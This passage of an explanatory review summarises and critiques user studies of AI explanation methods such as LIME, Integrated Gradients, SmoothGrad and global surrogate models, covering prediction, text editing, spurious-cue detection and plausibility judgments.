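If people understand why a model gives its answers, they should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this using two neural networks and 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

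In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the network's output for new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer. In the other kind, students saw an input with its output and predicted what the network would do with an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original.

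LIME, limited to five features, raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. On the film reviews it added 1 point, well within the margin of error. None of the other four methods showed a clear benefit on either dataset. The census result has a p-value of 0.014, but it is the strongest of ten comparisons. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would occur about 13% of the time. The census result is therefore encouraging but not conclusive evidence for LIME on tabular data.

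A list of five words can be easy to read and still mislead. In one example, the network rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when three of the words changed. LIME's explanation included all three words, each with a weight below 0.04 in size, while the surrogate's constant was 0.91. Because almost the entire score came from the constant, a student who trusted these numbers would have expected the rating to stay positive.

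*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that saliency maps gave people limited help in predicting an image classifier's output. The study didn't include a gradient method. Participants who saw the maps predicted the output correctly 60.7% of the time. They did worse than chance when the classifier was wrong, which is when users most need to know what it will do. They were correct 46.9% of the time when it labeled an image with an object that wasn't there, and 36.7% of the time when it missed an object.

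*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, reports that outcomes vary widely and that recent findings have severely dampened the early optimism.

### Editing a text to change the model's mind

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct user study comparing a surrogate method with a gradient method. They thought that predicting a model's output might be too hard after a few examples, but that people might still learn which words raise or lower it. So they also asked participants to edit a text to make the model less confident in its answer.

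The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this, so they have few useful preconceptions about it. The two models were BERT, which was 89.8% accurate, and a logistic regression on single words, which was 87.8% accurate. The study had 173 participants, about 25 per group. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes.

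For each review, participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the text without changing the experience it described. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not add a rude receptionist. The screen showed the model's confidence and updated it as they typed. During training, participants also saw highlights on certain words, which were updated after every edit. The test reviews had no highlights, so participants had to rely on what they had learned.

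For BERT, there were four kinds of help besides a control group without explanations:

- LIME.
- Integrated Gradients.
- Highlights from a linear "student" model, trained to imitate BERT on some 13,700 other hotel reviews.
- The student's highlights plus a list of its 20 strongest words for each class.

An edit "flips" a review if it changes the model's answer. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group:

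| Help during training | Reviews flipped in training | Reviews flipped at test | Drop in confidence at test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 23.6%* | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student's highlights | 32.2%* | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student's highlights and word lists | 40.6%* | 31.6%* | 23.6* |

Neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients helped people at test time. Integrated Gradients helped while the highlights were on the screen, but LIME did not. The groups were small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. The 95% interval for the effect of Integrated Gradients on flips at test time runs from a loss of 6.7 percentage points to a gain of 9.1.

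In 67% of cases, the first word participants replaced in a review was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words, compared with 51% for Integrated Gradients. But edits to LIME's words lowered BERT's confidence less. This may be because LIME estimates the effect of removing words, while participants often replaced them with similar ones, but Arora and colleagues didn't test this.

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of the model's answer, which were right between 53% and 61% of the time in every group. This was also true of the logistic regression, where the highlights showed the model's exact weights. Seeing those weights raised the share of flipped reviews from 8.2% to 36.7% in training, but only from 15.0% to 16.0% at test, when people could no longer see them.

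### Why the student model helped

The student is a *global* linear surrogate, with one weight per word for all reviews. LIME instead fits a new linear model around each review, so a word's weight can change from one review to the next. The student's success is therefore not evidence for the local fitting that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed.

A global model suits this test because participants had to apply what they learned to new reviews. A rule such as "this word makes a review look fake" helps with that only if it holds across reviews. LIME's explanations could be accurate for every training review and still not help people judge new ones.

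The word lists also suggested words to add, whereas highlights can only mark words already in the text. About a fifth of participants' edits used words from the lists. The clear improvement in test results came from combining the lists with the student's highlights. Without the lists, the improvement from the highlights was significant only at the weaker 10% level.

A global surrogate can be wrong about single cases. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, so on roughly one in eight it gave the opposite answer and couldn't explain BERT's. Someone who wants to know how BERT generally behaves may accept such errors, but the rejected loan applicant who wants to know about her own file probably shouldn't.

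The results also don't show that gradients are less useful than fitted models, because the experiment didn't include a global explanation made from gradients. An analyst could make one without a surrogate by averaging each word's gradient score over thousands of reviews and printing the highest-scoring words, much as Baehrens and colleagues averaged gradients over molecules. The results favour global explanations over local ones for this task, but they don't show which kind of global explanation works best.

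### Noticing a flaw that nobody has mentioned

In the husky experiment, students were much more likely to mention the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but nearly half had already thought of it. An engineer checking a new model usually has no hint of what the false cue might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this harder case by training image classifiers to rely on a false cue. The cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, appeared only in the training images of one class.

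They gave 200 people either a sound or a flawed classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were told that the model might rely on a false cue and others weren't. The explanations were SmoothGrad, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept chosen by the user, and a ranking of the most influential training images. These are the median ratings:

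| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that with one, only the concept method led people to reject the flawed model. This is fair if "effective" means that people reject the model. But without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. It seems to have made people hesitate, which has some value, though a median of 3 would hardly stop a hospital from using the model. With a warning, the SmoothGrad medians were again 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one, but the flawed model's ratings no longer differed significantly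 from those it got without an explanation.

The maps may be part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely a saliency map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the false cue, on a scale where unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. On the same tagged images, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the dog classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that didn't. A user who sees a bright tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. When the false cue was a blurred background, even someone who knew what to look for couldn't reliably find it in the maps.

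The study didn't test LIME or any other surrogate, so it can't show whether a surrogate would have done better. Its advice for saliency maps is to choose a suspicious cue first, then compute the map for images that contain the cue and for the class that cue belongs to.

### Explanations that people like

Each of these experiments has a right answer, such as the model's output or the presence of a flaw. Asking people whether an explanation seems good is easier, but their answers can be misleading. Hase and Bansal's students rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7. For the film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.78, although it barely improved the students' predictions. Students also showed no sign of doing better with explanations they rated highly.

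Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, checked whether people can tell a real explanation from a fake one. They took ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In half of the reviews they highlighted the five words with the highest gradient scores, and in the other half random words outside the top five. They asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly supported the classification.

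Participants scored a point for each real explanation they accepted and each fake one they rejected. They averaged 6.43 out of 10, where guessing would give 5. They accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations, so a gradient explanation cut to five words is readable. But they rejected only 2.41 of the five fakes, slightly less than half. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who already know the classification invent a connection to whatever is highlighted.

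They conclude that simple gradients don't help people assess a model, but the survey doesn't support a conclusion that broad. Random words from an angry review can easily be negative, so accepting them isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants also judged whether the words made sense as reasons, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The survey does show that plausibility is a poor way to detect a false explanation, but this weakness isn't specific to gradients.

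Experience with machine learning may not solve the problem. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 practitioners at a large technology company to compare surrogate explanations of news summaries written by a language model. In one comparison, the surrogates were fitted to different scores of how the model responded to altered versions of the article. One score was the model's probability of writing the original summary, and the other was the similarity between its new summary and the original. With a variant of LIME, 54.5% of the practitioners thought the similarity version better explained how the model produced its summary, and 35.2% chose the probability version. Yet in automated tests that removed the highest-ranked parts of the text, the probability version performed well most consistently across different measures of the change.

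The practitioners' judgments of the methods also differed from the test results. They judged the LIME variant significantly more faithful than a local version of SHAP, although both scored 14.7 in the removal test for this model and dataset. They saw no significant difference between the LIME variant and another SHAP method that scored only 10.7. They also had no clear preference for finer units, as 56% preferred a mixture of sentences and smaller pieces and 44% preferred whole sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured how faithful the explanations seemed to people rather than how faithful they were.

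Trust is no better as a measure. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites evidence that some users trust a model more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. A developer who measures only whether users trust the model more could therefore count a harmful explanation as a success. Galinkin's conclusion that relying on LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP may be worse than not using them is too sweeping, given LIME's result on the census data and the edits people made while viewing Integrated Gradients explanations.
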